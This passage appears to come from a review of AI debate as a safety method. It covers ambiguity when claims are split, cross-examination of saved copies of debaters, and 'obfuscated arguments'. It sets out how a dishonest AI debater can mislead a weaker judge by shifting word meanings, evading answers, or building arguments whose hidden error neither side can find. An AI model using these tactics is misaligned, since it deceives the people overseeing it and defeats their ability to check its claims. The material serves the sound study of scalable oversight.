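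The penalty for another round has to be small enough that the honest debater can still gain by correcting small errors. In the example of the claim with a 98% chance of being true, the honest debater's average lead over one who exaggerated was 0.086 nats, so a penalty of 0.1 nats would outweigh the benefit of protecting that lead. But if the penalty is close to zero, a dishonest debater can stall whenever it helps, for instance because the judge is getting tired.

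### Subclaims that depend on each other

When an honest debater doubts two related subclaims, saying how likely the second is if the first is true can also give the judge an easier question to decide. Suppose the dishonest debater says that a flat is a five-minute walk from the station and that it costs less than £200,000. The honest debater knows neither the address nor the price, but knows that no flat that close to the station costs so little.

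Under Barnes and Christiano's rule, when one debater writes a series of questions, both debaters must answer each question as if the writer's earlier answers were right. The second question therefore becomes whether the flat costs less than £200,000 *if* it is a five-minute walk from the station. The honest debater can answer that it certainly does not. The judge can settle this with general information about local prices, without finding out where the flat is.

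Breaking a claim into parts and disputing one of them works well when two subclaims directly contradict each other. In a long argument, the honest debater may know that one of dozens of subclaims is wrong but not which one, and the doubt about each may be too small for the judge to act on.

### A subclaim loses its context

All these repairs depend on a subclaim meaning the same thing in its own round as it did in the original argument. But Barnes and colleagues thought that separating a small piece of an argument from its context would probably introduce a lot of ambiguity.

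In their prime-counting example, the dishonest debater has to defend the false claim that there are five primes up to 10, and might say that there are three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is right only if "between" includes 5, but then the debater has counted 5 twice. Someone looking at both subclaims can see that "between" must exclude 5 for the argument to work, which leaves 7 as the only prime and makes the second count wrong. In a round about the second subclaim alone, the debater can include 5 and appear to be right.

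The honest debater can try reminding the judge what the opponent said in the earlier round. In a physics debate, the honest debater explained that the opponent had first used "displacement" for all the water the iceberg pushed aside, and was now defending a claim about the ice alone. Barnes and colleagues found that such explanations did not work reliably, which is one reason they turned to cross-examination.

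### How a fact-checking program handles ambiguity

Many automated fact-checkers also split text into small claims and check each one. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, present a program called Claimify that uses a language model to do the splitting. It first removes material that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice, and then looks for two kinds of ambiguity:

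- **Unclear reference:** in "They will update the policy next year", it may be unclear who "they" are, which policy this is and which year comes next.
- **Unclear structure:** if AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, each company may have done both, or one may have worked on energy and the other on agriculture.

If the context would lead most readers to the same interpretation of an ambiguous sentence, Claimify rewrites the sentence to make that interpretation explicit. Otherwise it discards the entire sentence, even if parts of it are clear.

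Metropolitansky and Larson tested Claimify on 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot, containing 6,490 sentences. Claimify discarded fewer than one in ten sentences as ambiguous. A language model classified 99% of the claims Claimify extracted as following from the original text. The researchers judged 80 claims from four programs themselves and disagreed with the model on five.

A claim can follow from a text and still leave out important context. Suppose a podcast about electric vehicles mentions John Smith's support for government regulations, and a program extracts the claim "John Smith supports government regulations". Because the claim doesn't mention electric vehicles, a fact-checker who finds that he opposes regulating AI might mark it false, although the original sentence was true. Other omissions are harmless. A claim that "the court" halted the Florida recount in Bush's favor doesn't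 need to name the court, because it can only be the US Supreme Court.

Metropolitansky and Larson therefore tested whether missing context changed the verdict. They compared each claim with a version that included as much context as possible, searching for evidence on each version separately and checking whether the evidence supported that version. The two verdicts differed for about 12% of the claims produced by Claimify, which did slightly better than the three other programs. Missing context may not explain all of these cases, because the two searches could return different pages. The rate is still high, given that nobody wrote the text to exploit the splitting.

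A debate judge could not copy Claimify by ignoring every ambiguous sentence, for the same reasons that a judge cannot rule against every ambiguous claim. Metropolitansky and Larson did not measure how accurately Claimify detects ambiguity, so it is unclear how much a judge could rely on its warnings.

### When splitting makes checking more accurate

Splitting a claim should help when it combines one false detail with several true ones. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes how strong evidence for two parts of a claim can lead a model to accept the whole, even though the evidence contradicts the third part. In its example, the model got the right answer once it checked the third part separately. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports a similar error, in which its program failed to split a complex statement and accepted it on partial evidence.

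Whether splitting improves accuracy overall depends on the checker. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared three methods of splitting text (VeriScore, Wice and FactScore) with leaving it whole, using language models of different strengths as checkers. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of a checker's accuracy on supported texts and its accuracy on unsupported texts, so guessing scores 50%.

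| Text | Checker | Whole | VeriScore | Wice | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims from Wikipedia | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
| Claims from Wikipedia | MiniCheck | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| Answers from ChatGPT | MiniCheck | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| Answers from ChatGPT | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

On the short Wikipedia claims, two of the three methods helped the weaker checker, AlignScore, and all three hurt the stronger one, MiniCheck. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced the stronger checker, had already found that having GPT-4 check claims in two to four parts made almost no difference and cost two to four times as much.

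Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let A(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Splitting helps if

A(*k*_part) × (1 − *E*) > A(*k*_whole) × (1 − *e*)

where *e* is the error from one search for evidence, and *E* is the combined error from splitting the text and searching for evidence on every part. Say that *e* is 2% and *E* is 10%. A weak checker that scores 60% on whole texts and 75% on parts improves from 58.8% to 67.5%. A strong checker that scores 90% and 94% drops from 88.2% to 84.6%.

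The length of the input matters for the same reason. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues built inputs of one to nine single-sentence claims each and told a model to split each input into a fixed number of parts. They scored the results using F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that falls if the checker accepts unsupported text or rejects supported text. For single claims, F1 fell from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine parts. For inputs of six claims, it rose from 0.68 without splitting to 0.79 with two parts, then fell back to 0.68 with nine.

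This is mildly encouraging for debate, where the judge is weaker than the debaters and the arguments are long. But a fact-checker may make a mistake on any part it checks, while a debate judge rules on only one part, which a dishonest debater may have chosen because the judge is likely to get it wrong.

Some of the damage comes from errors in splitting, which can be fixed. Hu and colleagues found that splitting could leave out context, create vague references, repeat information or change the meaning. When they had a model check for these errors and redo the splitting, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with FactScore on the ChatGPT answers rose from 57.9% to 67.0%. In a debate, the opponent could point out these errors if the rules allow objections to how an argument is divided.

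Results for numerical claims also conflict. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting raised F1 by 31.6%, but *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it made a newer model less accurate, as some of the smaller questions drew the model's reasoning towards side issues. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) suggests using the checker's confidence to decide how finely to split a text, since confidence and accuracy rose and fell together in its experiments.

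### Giving each part its own evidence

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, suspected that earlier results conflicted partly because checkers did not get the right evidence for each part. They split 399 Twitter rumors into 1,169 subclaims, and annotators marked the passages in news articles that bore on each one. A language model then judged whether the rumors were true:

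| What the model received | F1 |
|---|---|
| The whole rumor and all the evidence | 0.564 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, and all the evidence repeated for each | 0.587 |
| Subclaims with correct verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.627 |
| Subclaims without verdicts, each with its own evidence | 0.549 |

Matching the evidence to each subclaim helped only when the model was also told which subclaims were true. Without that information, the model did slightly worse than when it judged whole rumors. A recursive debate cannot assume it already has reliable verdicts on subclaims, because it is supposed to produce them.

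Akhter and colleagues also argue that calling a subclaim unverified is safer than guessing. One of their checkers labeled 35% of subclaims unverified, compared with 16% for another. The first checker was much worse at classifying subclaims, but the final verdicts based on its answers were almost as accurate (0.584 against 0.596). This is weak evidence, because its results varied widely between runs. The judge of the last round also doesn't have this option under the 2019 debate rules, which require the judge to pick a side.

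### Keeping the context attached

Another solution is to keep the necessary context with each part. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that puts France's population at 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. One existing program extracts "France has population of 64.5 million" and puts the date and the exclusion in separate claims. TriQua attaches them to the main claim as qualifiers, and the checker can mark any of them as wrong.

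On a set of short claims that came with evidence, TriQua scored an F1 of 85.9%, compared with 81.1% and 83.6% for two other splitting programs. Checking the claims whole was slightly better, at 86.2%. The gap was larger with a smaller model, which scored 87.6% on whole claims and 83.5% with TriQua. Liu and colleagues found that TriQua was often too strict, because it rejected a claim if any part failed. They also point out that this test favored whole claims, since the checker did not have to search for evidence.

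Qualifiers would take up scarce space in a debate. The sentence "France has a population of 64.5 million." is 40 characters long. Adding the date and the exclusion makes it 84, a third of the space for an entire argument.

In the research it covers, *SoK* also finds no criterion guaranteeing that breaking a claim into parts preserves its truth. It notes that formal methods work better on arithmetic. A system that checked financial claims against company filings accepted none of 600 false claims, while other systems accepted between 6 and 92. Counting the primes between two numbers is similarly favorable for debate, provided the debaters agree on what "between" means.

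In ordinary text, most splitting errors may be harmless. *VetScore* (2026) examined 120 passages that its fact-checker for veterinary answers had split, and found problems with how 11 of them were split. In five of those, the meaning had shifted slightly. Correcting all the problems changed the average score by only 0.006. But a dishonest debater could make one of those five shifts the topic of the last round, where it would decide the entire debate.

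## Cross-examining copies of a debater to fix what it meant

A debater can switch between two meanings of a claim because, by the time it has to explain what it meant, it knows which part of its argument the opponent is attacking. Barnes and colleagues therefore added a rule, called cross-examination, that lets the opponent question a copy of the debater that does not know this.

The estate agent said that a flat was five minutes from the station, so the buyer wouldn't need a car. He could evade each challenge because he heard it before he explained what he meant. Suppose you could instead ask several copies of him, each made just as he finished that sentence, whether he meant five minutes on foot or by car. If the copies say "by car", you can dispute that the buyer needs no car. If they say "on foot", you can dispute the distance. If they disagree, you can quote two conflicting answers.

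### How it works

Under the 2019 rules, a cross-examination goes as follows:

1. Whenever a debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
2. Later in the debate, the opponent picks one of those texts and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters, out of the judge's sight.
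4. The opponent may show the judge the question and answer in place of an argument. The transcript identifies the debater whose copy answered.

The opponent can put the same question to about ten copies of the debater and choose which answer to show. The copies cannot communicate with each other. Barnes and Christiano explain that a copy also does not know which subclaim became the topic of the next round. The judge reads only the exchanges that a debater quotes, so most of the questioning takes none of the judge's time.

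If the debaters are language models, cross-examining copies of them doesn't require storing anything. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that one can run the same model several times or delete the later messages from its input. In their version, the judge can question copies too.

Cross-examination has much the same effect as making debaters write down every claim in advance, which Barnes found unworkable. A debater does not have to foresee every question, but its copies will answer any question as if it had been foreseen. The debaters can also question each other before choosing what to dispute, and collect claims they both accept, which the judge can take as true.

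Theorists also use "cross-examination" for other procedures. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use it for a procedure in which one debater writes out an entire computation and the other points to a wrong step. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) calls a debater who accepts or disputes the opponent's probability for each step a "cross-examiner". Neither procedure involves asking what a statement meant.

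### Primes "between" 5 and 10

In the prime-counting example, the dishonest debater supports its false claim that there are five primes up to 10 by counting three up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10".

Before objecting, the honest debater asks a copy to define "between 5 and 10" using the signs <, > and =. There are two answers that might help the dishonest debater:

| The copy's definition | Primes in the range | What the honest debater disputes |
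|---|---|---|
| More than 5 and at most 10 | 7 | The second count, which should be one |
| At least 5 and at most 10 | 5 and 7 | The addition, which counts 5 twice |

In the version Barnes and colleagues describe, the copy gives the first definition. The next round is about whether that range contains two primes, and the judge only has to check the numbers from 6 to 10. If the dishonest debater later says that the range includes 5, the honest debater can quote the copy.

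The honest debater could have asked about this one word openly, so cross-examination is more useful when an argument contains too many unclear words to settle in front of the judge.

### An iceberg whose displacement increases

The iceberg in this example contains a large air bubble and floats in a full tub. The dishonest debater says that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so the water spills over. In fact, the water level stays the same.

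Suppose the iceberg weighs 900 kg, so it displaces 900 litres of water with or without the air. If the bubble takes up 100 litres below the waterline, only 800 litres of ice are under water at first. Once the air escapes and water fills the hole, the ice sinks until 900 litres of it are under water. The ice alone now displaces 100 litres more, but the whole iceberg still displaces 900 litres.

The honest debater asks copies of the opponent whether "the iceberg's displacement" means the ice and air below the waterline or only the ice. Barnes and colleagues examine three possible responses.

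If most copies say that "displacement" refers only to the ice, the claim that displacement increases is true. The honest debater accepts it but disputes the next step, because the water spills over only if the *total* displacement increases, and the opponent's definition leaves out the air.

If most copies say the debater meant the ice and the air, the spilling would follow from an increase in displacement, but displacement does not increase. The honest debater instead disputes the claim that displacement increases, pointing out that the air escapes from the water rather than sinking lower in it.

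If the copies refuse to answer, or say that neither description is right, the honest debater rephrases the question to address any reasonable complaint. If they still won't answer, the honest debater can quote their replies to show the judge that the opponent is being evasive. Barnes and colleagues only hoped this would work.

A quotation gives the definition in the opponent's own words, so the judge can follow it more easily than the honest debater's account of how the opponent used the word in an earlier round.

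Honest debaters also use words in more than one sense. A commenter on the writeup gave the example of *x* standing for 2 in one place and 4 in another because the debater squared it in between. The commenter thought this would probably cause no trouble, since the context makes each meaning clear, and a copy of an honest debater can use that context to explain what the debater meant.

### The argument from long computations

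Barnes and colleagues also return to their example of a computer whose memory is too large to describe in the debate to show how cross-examination helps. They model the computer as a Turing machine, which changes one cell of its memory at a time according to fixed rules. Suppose it runs for 2^100 steps and the dishonest debater falsely claims that it finishes in state C.

In the first round, the dishonest debater says that the machine starts in state A, is in state B halfway through and ends in state C. In this example, exactly one halfway state follows from A and exactly one leads to C. Because C is wrong, these two halfway states differ in at least one bit. The honest debater asks for the value of one such bit in B. If the answer matches the state that follows from A, the second half of the computation contains an error, and otherwise the first half does.

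This stops working in later rounds. The dishonest debater then gives only rough descriptions of three states, X, Y and Z, so there is no longer a single pair of states to compare.

Suppose that at the start of the debate the dishonest debater has a value in mind for every bit of every state, and that copies saved then give this value more than half the time. The honest debater knows what those copies would answer, so it can proceed as if the opponent had written every state down. In each round it picks a half that contains a wrong step. After a hundred rounds, the two debaters disagree about a single step, which involves few enough bits for the judge to read.

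If the dishonest debater gives the same values its copies would give, the judge can see that the step breaks the machine's rules. If it changes a bit, the honest debater asks the early copies for that bit. Each copy is more likely than not to contradict the new value, so the chance that at least one of ten does is over 99.9%.

A debater with no fixed value in mind will almost always be caught too, because if its copies answer at random, all ten will agree only about 0.2% of the time.

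### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE. A computer with about enough memory to hold one transcript could play through every possible debate, erasing each before starting the next, and work out which side wins with best play.

This search relies on each debater being able to adapt every statement to everything before it. A copy cannot do this and has to give an answer that works however the debate has gone since, so the computer can no longer consider each possible debate separately.

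Barnes and Christiano report that cross-examination extends debate to every problem in NEXP (nondeterministic exponential time). These are yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in at most 2^*p*(*n*) steps, where *n* is the length of the question and *p* is a polynomial. The proof can be exponentially long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE and is thought to be much larger.

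Suppose a short program defines 2^100 exams and computes whether any two of them share a student. A debater claims that the exams fit into three time slots with no student having two exams at once. Nobody could write such a timetable down, but the opponent can pick two exams that share a student and ask one copy of the debater for the slot of the first and another copy for the slot of the second. A single copy that heard both questions could simply name two different slots. Separate copies, each hearing only one question, have to answer from the same imaginary timetable. If no valid timetable exists, some pair of questions will then reveal two exams that share a student and have the same slot.

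Barnes and Christiano took this result as a sign that debate could reward the correct answer whenever there is an argument for it that people can follow step by step, even if the argument is far too long for anybody to read. But the result depends on several assumptions:

- The debaters have unlimited computing power and play as well as possible.
- The copies answer independently.
- The honest debater can predict how the opponent's copies will answer.
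- The judge decides the last small question correctly.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues single out unlimited computing power as the weak point and design rules for an honest debater with less of it.

The assumption about predicting answers is also doubtful. Barnes and colleagues justified it on the grounds that the two debaters are copies of each other and so know the same things. A reader pointed out in the comments on the writeup that this does not follow. If you and a copy of yourself each had to solve a different puzzle as fast as possible, you would concentrate on your own and learn little about the other. The reply was that both debaters could be outputs of one network and share its internal calculations as well as its trained weights, though it was uncertain whether this would be the right design.

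An honest debater who cannot predict the copies' answers can still question them to find out. This is enough to clarify one unclear phrase about an iceberg, but not to find one revealing bit among more bits than the debater could ever ask about.

### Substitutes for copies in human debates

Nobody can copy a person halfway through a debate, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two rules meant to give human debaters similar incentives.

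Under good-faith backtracking, a debater who gets an unexpected answer to a question can take the debate back to the round the question was about. Suppose you chose an objection because you expected your opponent to say that "displacement" included the air. If the opponent says it means only the ice, you both return to the earlier round, where the opponent confirms that definition and you can choose a different objection.

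If a debate ends without either debater going back again, both could predict the answers they wanted to use, so the result should be the same as if they had committed to those answers from the start. However, a debater who is about to lose could keep going back forever, so the rule relies on people not abusing it. The debaters also have to tell each other enough to avoid constant surprises. In theory, a debate under this rule could take exponentially long.

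The other version uses teams of two. Call the debaters Ann and Ben. Their partners leave the room before the debate starts. Ann and Ben can write notes about what they mean, which both can read but the judge cannot. If Ann suspects that Ben has changed what he meant by an earlier statement, she can challenge his answer:

1. Ben's partner reads the debate and the notes up to that statement and answers the same question.
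2. Ann's partner reads the whole debate and sees both answers, without knowing who wrote which.
3. If Ann's partner correctly guesses which answer came from Ben's partner, Ann's team wins the debate.

If Ben has stuck to his original meaning, the two answers should look alike, so Ann's partner can only guess. If he has adapted his answer to the later debate, the two answers should differ in a predictable way.

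Barnes and colleagues had not tested the team version, and commenters soon found problems with it. A blind guess is right half the time, so a team that thinks it has a 20% chance of winning does better by issuing a challenge, even if it suspects nothing. The threat of losing the debate for a wrong guess doesn't deter a team that expected to lose anyway. One commenter called this a fatal flaw and said that an unjustified challenge should have almost no chance of success.

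A challenge also leaks information, because the challenger's partner can read the entire debate. A debater who has given two conflicting answers could issue a challenge just to show a teammate which one to support. Allowing only one challenge per debate might make things worse, since a dishonest team could use it up early to stop the honest team from using it later.

The first commenter instead proposed asking Ben and his partner the same yes-or-no question, with Ben's team losing if they disagree. This avoids the coin toss and does not involve Ann's partner. But Ann could then win by asking an obscure, irrelevant question that two honest people might well answer differently, such as whether a falling tree makes a sound if nobody hears it.

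Ben and his partner could also agree to always say "yes". Asking one of them the opposite question would prevent this, as long as they can't tell which version they got. Another reply was that Ann can phrase her question so that "yes" helps her case.

Yes-or-no questions also miss some kinds of cheating. In a word-guessing game, for example, your opponent could secretly switch to another word whenever you get close. If each new word fits all the earlier answers, you won't find any inconsistency. Asking the opponent and a partner to *name* the word works better, because they can agree only if the word was in their notes from the start. Someone then has to decide whether answers like "dog" and "canine" count as the same.

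### How a dishonest debater might respond

The simplest way for a debater to avoid committing to a meaning is to give no definite answer. If asked whether C is true, a copy might reply that the question is badly framed and that C is neither true nor false. Barnes and colleagues answer that the debater then cannot use C in its argument, because the opponent can quote this reply. A debater that makes no specific claims cannot support its conclusion.

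That reply assumes the judge will recognise evasion and hold it against the debater. In court, evasive answers can help a witness. Zheng, Li and Beaver (2025), in *Strategic Dialogue Assessment*, studied 3,325 question-answer pairs from cross-examinations in three well-known American criminal trials, including O.J. Simpson's. In one of their examples, a flight attendant is asked whether she falsified an incident report, and she says a colleague once "corrected" one. This doesn't answer the question, but it implies she did nothing wrong and leaves her little to retract later.

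GPT-4o judged that this answer hurt the flight attendant, but it helped her. Zheng and colleagues found that larger models generally agreed more with human judgements of such answers, but models trained to reason step by step often did worse. A model judging a debate might therefore misjudge a quoted answer. If it treats every indirect answer as damaging, it will also penalise honest debaters for being cautious.

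A narrower follow-up question can sometimes get past an evasive answer. In one trial, a prosecutor asked an expert on police coercion how many states and courts had refused to accept him as an expert. He replied that no state had. When the prosecutor repeated "How many courts?", he mentioned a case where a line of testimony that relied on his was rejected. The debate rules allow the same tactic, since a debater can question a copy about an earlier answer.

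Trick questions are less dangerous in AI debates than in the yes-or-no version for human teams, because an inconsistent answer does not automatically lose the debate and the judge can decide that it is irrelevant to the dispute. But a dishonest debater gains an advantage by choosing one answer out of ten. If an honest debater's copies misread a question 5% of the time, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will do so, and the opponent can show the judge only that answer. Requiring the questioner to report how all ten copies answered would expose this and take only a few extra words.

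Barnes and colleagues also worried about how cross-examination would affect training. A dishonest debater benefits if its opponent doesn't know which meaning it will choose, but the debater's copies all have to choose the same one. The opponent is also a copy, so it can probably work out anything the debater's copies can.

Barnes and colleagues compare this to a game of rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two identical players. Teammates lose if they play different moves, and they cannot agree on a move in secret. If they each choose at random, they will usually fail to match, so they do better to settle on one move. The other team can then predict that move and beat it, which gives the first team a reason to change. Barnes and colleagues thought that such games have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies that both sides would want to keep. Training might therefore keep cycling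 through strategies without settling on one.

Honesty may be more stable than this comparison suggests. A predictable player loses at rock-paper-scissors because every move loses to another, but being predictable doesn't hurt an honest debater if the truth withstands every reply. In the iceberg debate, the dishonest debater may keep switching between "only the ice" and "ice and air" during training, but it should lose with either. The danger is greater if the judge sometimes accepts one of the false arguments, because the dishonest debater then has a reason to keep looking for it.

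Cross-examination might give a dishonest debater new ways to delay or confuse the debate to force a draw. Barnes and colleagues expected that further debates would reveal such tactics and that they could then change the rules to stop them.

### Evidence from questioning language models

Barnes and colleagues, who designed the cross-examination rule, reported that it seemed promising to them in several practical examples, but they did not run a controlled trial comparing debates with and without it. More recent experiments, in which researchers question language models, test some of the skills that cross-examination requires.

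One of these skills is asking a question that could reveal a contradiction. *Cross-Examiner* (Villa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that questions a model about its own explanations. In one example, a guest at a charity dinner donates items for auction and another hands out flyers. When asked who is giving, the model explained that the first guest was giving items, but then chose the second. The program breaks the question and the explanation into simple statements, looks for connected ones, and turns them into yes-or-no questions. It also predicts how the model should answer if it is consistent. Here it asked whether donating items implies giving them.

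Villa and colleagues tested this on explanations for 20 questions. People gave a follow-up question full marks if it could reveal a contradiction and came with the correct expected answer. The table compares the best version of the program with the best version of a simpler method, in which a language model wrote the questions without first breaking anything down.

| Result | Program | Language model alone |
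|---|---|---|
| Full marks from at least two of three raters | 45.0% | 38.3% |
| No follow-up question or no expected answer | 30.0% | 6.7% |

Many of the language model's other questions were clear but could not have revealed a contradiction. The program's failures are less of a problem because software can detect a missing question much more easily than a useless one. Still, fewer than half of the attempts produced a good question, and the models are now old. The experiment measured the quality of the questions but not how often they exposed a false explanation.

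Villa and colleagues found that explanations with more sentences led to better questions, because they contained more statements to compare. A debater limited to 250 characters gives its opponent much less to compare, so the opponent may first have to ask the copy to say more.

*PICon* (2026) uses a persistent questioner to test models that play invented people. If the character has a job, the questioner must eventually ask for the company's name, then the job title, the manager's name, the office location and the route to work. A debater could use similar chains of questions to make a vague claim specific. But *PICon* also instructs the questioner to assume that the identity is fake and to treat hedging and vagueness as signs of this. A debate judge could not assume that a debater who hedges is dishonest, because honest debaters hedge too.

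Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity while it answers. *Did you lie?* (2026) asks a model whether it lied in its last message and trains a detector on that activity as the model says yes or no. The detector's median balanced accuracy across models was 82%. It scored 79% both when the model was asked whether it had been honest and when it was asked whether its answer had been truthful. Unlike cross-examination, this method does not need two conflicting answers.

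But a debater who relies on ambiguity may never say anything it believes to be false. For example, "displacement increases" is true of the ice alone. *Telling FIBS* (2026), which also studies lie detection, covers only statements that a model believes to be false and explicitly excludes those that are misleading but true. A lie detector built to catch only believed falsehoods could miss equivocation even if it worked perfectly.

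### What cross-examination does to truthful witnesses

Cross-examination can also make honest people less accurate. *The effect of cross-examination on the accuracy of adult eyewitness testimony* (2011) reports an experiment in which 22 students watched a video of a staged theft and reported what they had seen. About four weeks later, a trainee barrister cross-examined them. The students changed many of their answers, including ones that had been correct. The barrister had instructions to get them to change their testimony on four points, and 73% of the students did so on at least one.

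Questioning can make a witness less accurate even if the witness is more likely to change a wrong answer than a right one. Suppose a witness starts with 80 right answers out of 100, then changes 30% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones under questioning. Even if every changed wrong answer becomes right, the number of right answers falls from 80 to 66.

The wording of a question can also cause errors. If the lockers in a video were blue, the literal answer to "Is it not right that the lockers were blue?" is "no", but someone who remembers them perfectly might say "yes". An honest debater's copy could make the same mistake, and the opponent could quote that answer as a contradiction.

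This evidence applies only partly to AI debaters. A copy of a model does not forget the event over four weeks, and an hour of questioning does not wear it down if each question goes to a fresh copy. But a leading question can influence a model in a single exchange, and ten copies that see the same leading question may all make the same mistake. The judge should therefore always see the question along with the answer, as the 2019 rules require, and the honest debater needs a chance to point out that the question was misleading.

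### When every copy gives the same wrong answer

Consistency shows only that a debater has kept to one account. In the tax return example, neither accountant knows which of the shop's 4,000 receipts are false. Suppose the accountant who doubts the return asks ten copies of the one who prepared it about receipt 2,317, and all ten say it was for £300 of timber. They would agree whether or not anybody bought the timber, because that is what is written on the receipt.

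*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes the same difficulty in debates that break a problem into smaller ones. In the Turing machine argument, the honest debater avoided this because it had unlimited computing power, so it could work out the correct state at every step and compare it with what the copies would say. A debater with limited computing power might predict every answer the copies would give and still not know which one is false.

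A lie detector would not help here either, because the accountant does not believe that any particular receipt is false. Each of his copies can sincerely say that it is 99.9% sure of the receipt it is asked about. At that level of confidence, about four of the 4,000 receipts could still be false.

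## Arguments whose error neither side can find

The accountant who prepared the shop's tax return may not know that anything in it is false, but a debater can create this situation on purpose. In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano reported that a dishonest debater can often construct an argument with a fatal error that neither side can find. Their rules against evasion, misleading implications and ambiguity did not prevent this, and they had no other rule that would.

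Researchers had known for years that finding the best move in a debate may take more computing power than the debaters have. The new finding was that people debating physics in ordinary language could create this problem with arguments that looked much like honest ones.

### A recipe for hiding an error

The dishonest debater starts with an answer to defend and looks for a subclaim that meets four conditions:

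1. It is probably true if the answer is right.
2. It is about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Anyone who assumes it can use it to support the answer, even if it is actually false.
4. It sounds like something an honest debater would say.

The debater then argues that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer.

Suppose the accountant has to defend the claim that the shop made a loss. He might choose the subclaim that the shop's stock costs rose from the year before, and say that if they rose, the shop made a loss. Rising stock costs are likely if the shop lost money, but a profitable shop could easily have them too. The other accountant is sure that the shop made a profit, so she knows that one of his two statements is wrong. Which one depends on whether stock costs rose. She doesn't know what the shop paid for its stock, so she has to guess which statement to dispute.

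If she disputes the rise in costs, he supports it with another subclaim of the same type, perhaps that the main supplier raised its prices. If she disputes his conclusion from it, he can take the rise for granted while defending that conclusion. Over the rounds, he either ends up defending something that happens to be true or collects false assumptions that make his case easier to argue.

A dishonest debater does not need to know where the error in its argument is. It is better off not knowing, because then its copies cannot reveal the error under cross-examination, and an opponent with the same knowledge cannot work it out.

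### The same recipe in logic

Barnes and Christiano show why this works using statements that are simply true or false. Here P ⇒ Q means "if P, then Q", which is false only when P is true and Q is false. The debater has to defend F, which is false. It picks an unrelated statement A that both debaters consider 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- (1) A
- (2) A ⇒ F

Together these claims imply F. Because F is false, exactly one of the claims is false. It is claim (2) if A is true and claim (1) if A is false.

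To support claim (1), the debater picks another 50% statement, B, and claims:

- (1.1) B ⇒ A
- (1.2) (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A

To support claim (2), it picks C and does the same:

- (2.1) C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)
- (2.2) (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F)

Claim (1.2) looks strange, but it is just another way of saying "A or B", while (1.1) amounts to "A or not B". If A is true, both hold. If A is false, one of them fails, and B determines which. Claims (2.1) and (2.2) work the same way, with A ⇒ F in place of A. Exactly one of the four claims is therefore false in every case:

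| A | B | C | The false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | Either | True | (2.1) |
| True | Either | False | (2.2) |
| False | True | Either | (1.1) |
| False | False | Either | (1.2) |

If A, B and C are independent, each of the four claims has a 25% chance of being the false one. The debater can keep splitting every claim in the same way. Each new level doubles the number of claims, but only one of them is false.

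After ten levels there are 1,024 claims. Each debate follows one path to one of them, and the honest debater has to guess at every fork, so on average one debate in 1,024 reaches the false claim. A 95% chance of reaching it at least once would take about 3,070 debates (1 − (1 − 1/1,024)^3,070 ≈ 0.95), which is slower than reading all 1,024 claims.

There is a limit to how much changing the rules of debate can help. Li and colleagues proved a lower bound on the number of human verdicts needed to find a false part of an argument, when the rules can use verdicts on individual claims but nothing about how people reach them. If even the best argument for a claim splits it in two at each of *d* levels, and both halves must be true at every split, that number grows at least in proportion to 2^*d*.

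### The factors of a 617-digit number

Barnes and Christiano also give an example from cryptography, in which the question is whether RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes, has any prime factors smaller than itself. The honest debater says that it does because RSA-2048 fails a primality test, which can show that a number has such factors without finding them. The debater supports the test with a proof: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that any number that fails the test is not prime.

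The dishonest debater says that there are no factors. It picks a number X so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side, then claims that there are none below X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If it could always tell which range contained a factor, it could keep halving the range and find one after about a thousand steps. Factoring numbers of this size is extremely hard, and much encryption depends on that.

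The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. If both sides keep expanding their arguments, each debate eventually reaches a small statement that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a version in which the dishonest debater divides the numbers into many ranges and says of each range that it contains no factor. At most two of these statements are false, but the opponent may have to check them all. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) uses factoring to make a similar point, that producing the misleading argument is easy but finding its flaw is computationally intractable.

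Barnes and Christiano did not think this example would defeat debate. The honest debater might convince the judge that a proof about a primality test is much easier to check than a claim about unknown factors. The opponent's failure to find a mistake in the proof would then be good evidence that it has none, while nobody would expect the honest debater to have found a factor. A commenter asked why the judge could not check the whole honest proof. That might well be possible here, which is another reason to treat the example only as an illustration.

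Barnes returned to the difference in a comment on *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), saying that the debaters have mathematical concepts that let them quickly judge whether a proposed lemma is correct, but nothing similar for locating a factor.

### Counting primes with an estimate

Even the prime-counting debate can go wrong if the debaters' abilities are limited. Barnes and colleagues describe debaters who can count primes exactly over short ranges but only estimate the count over long ones.

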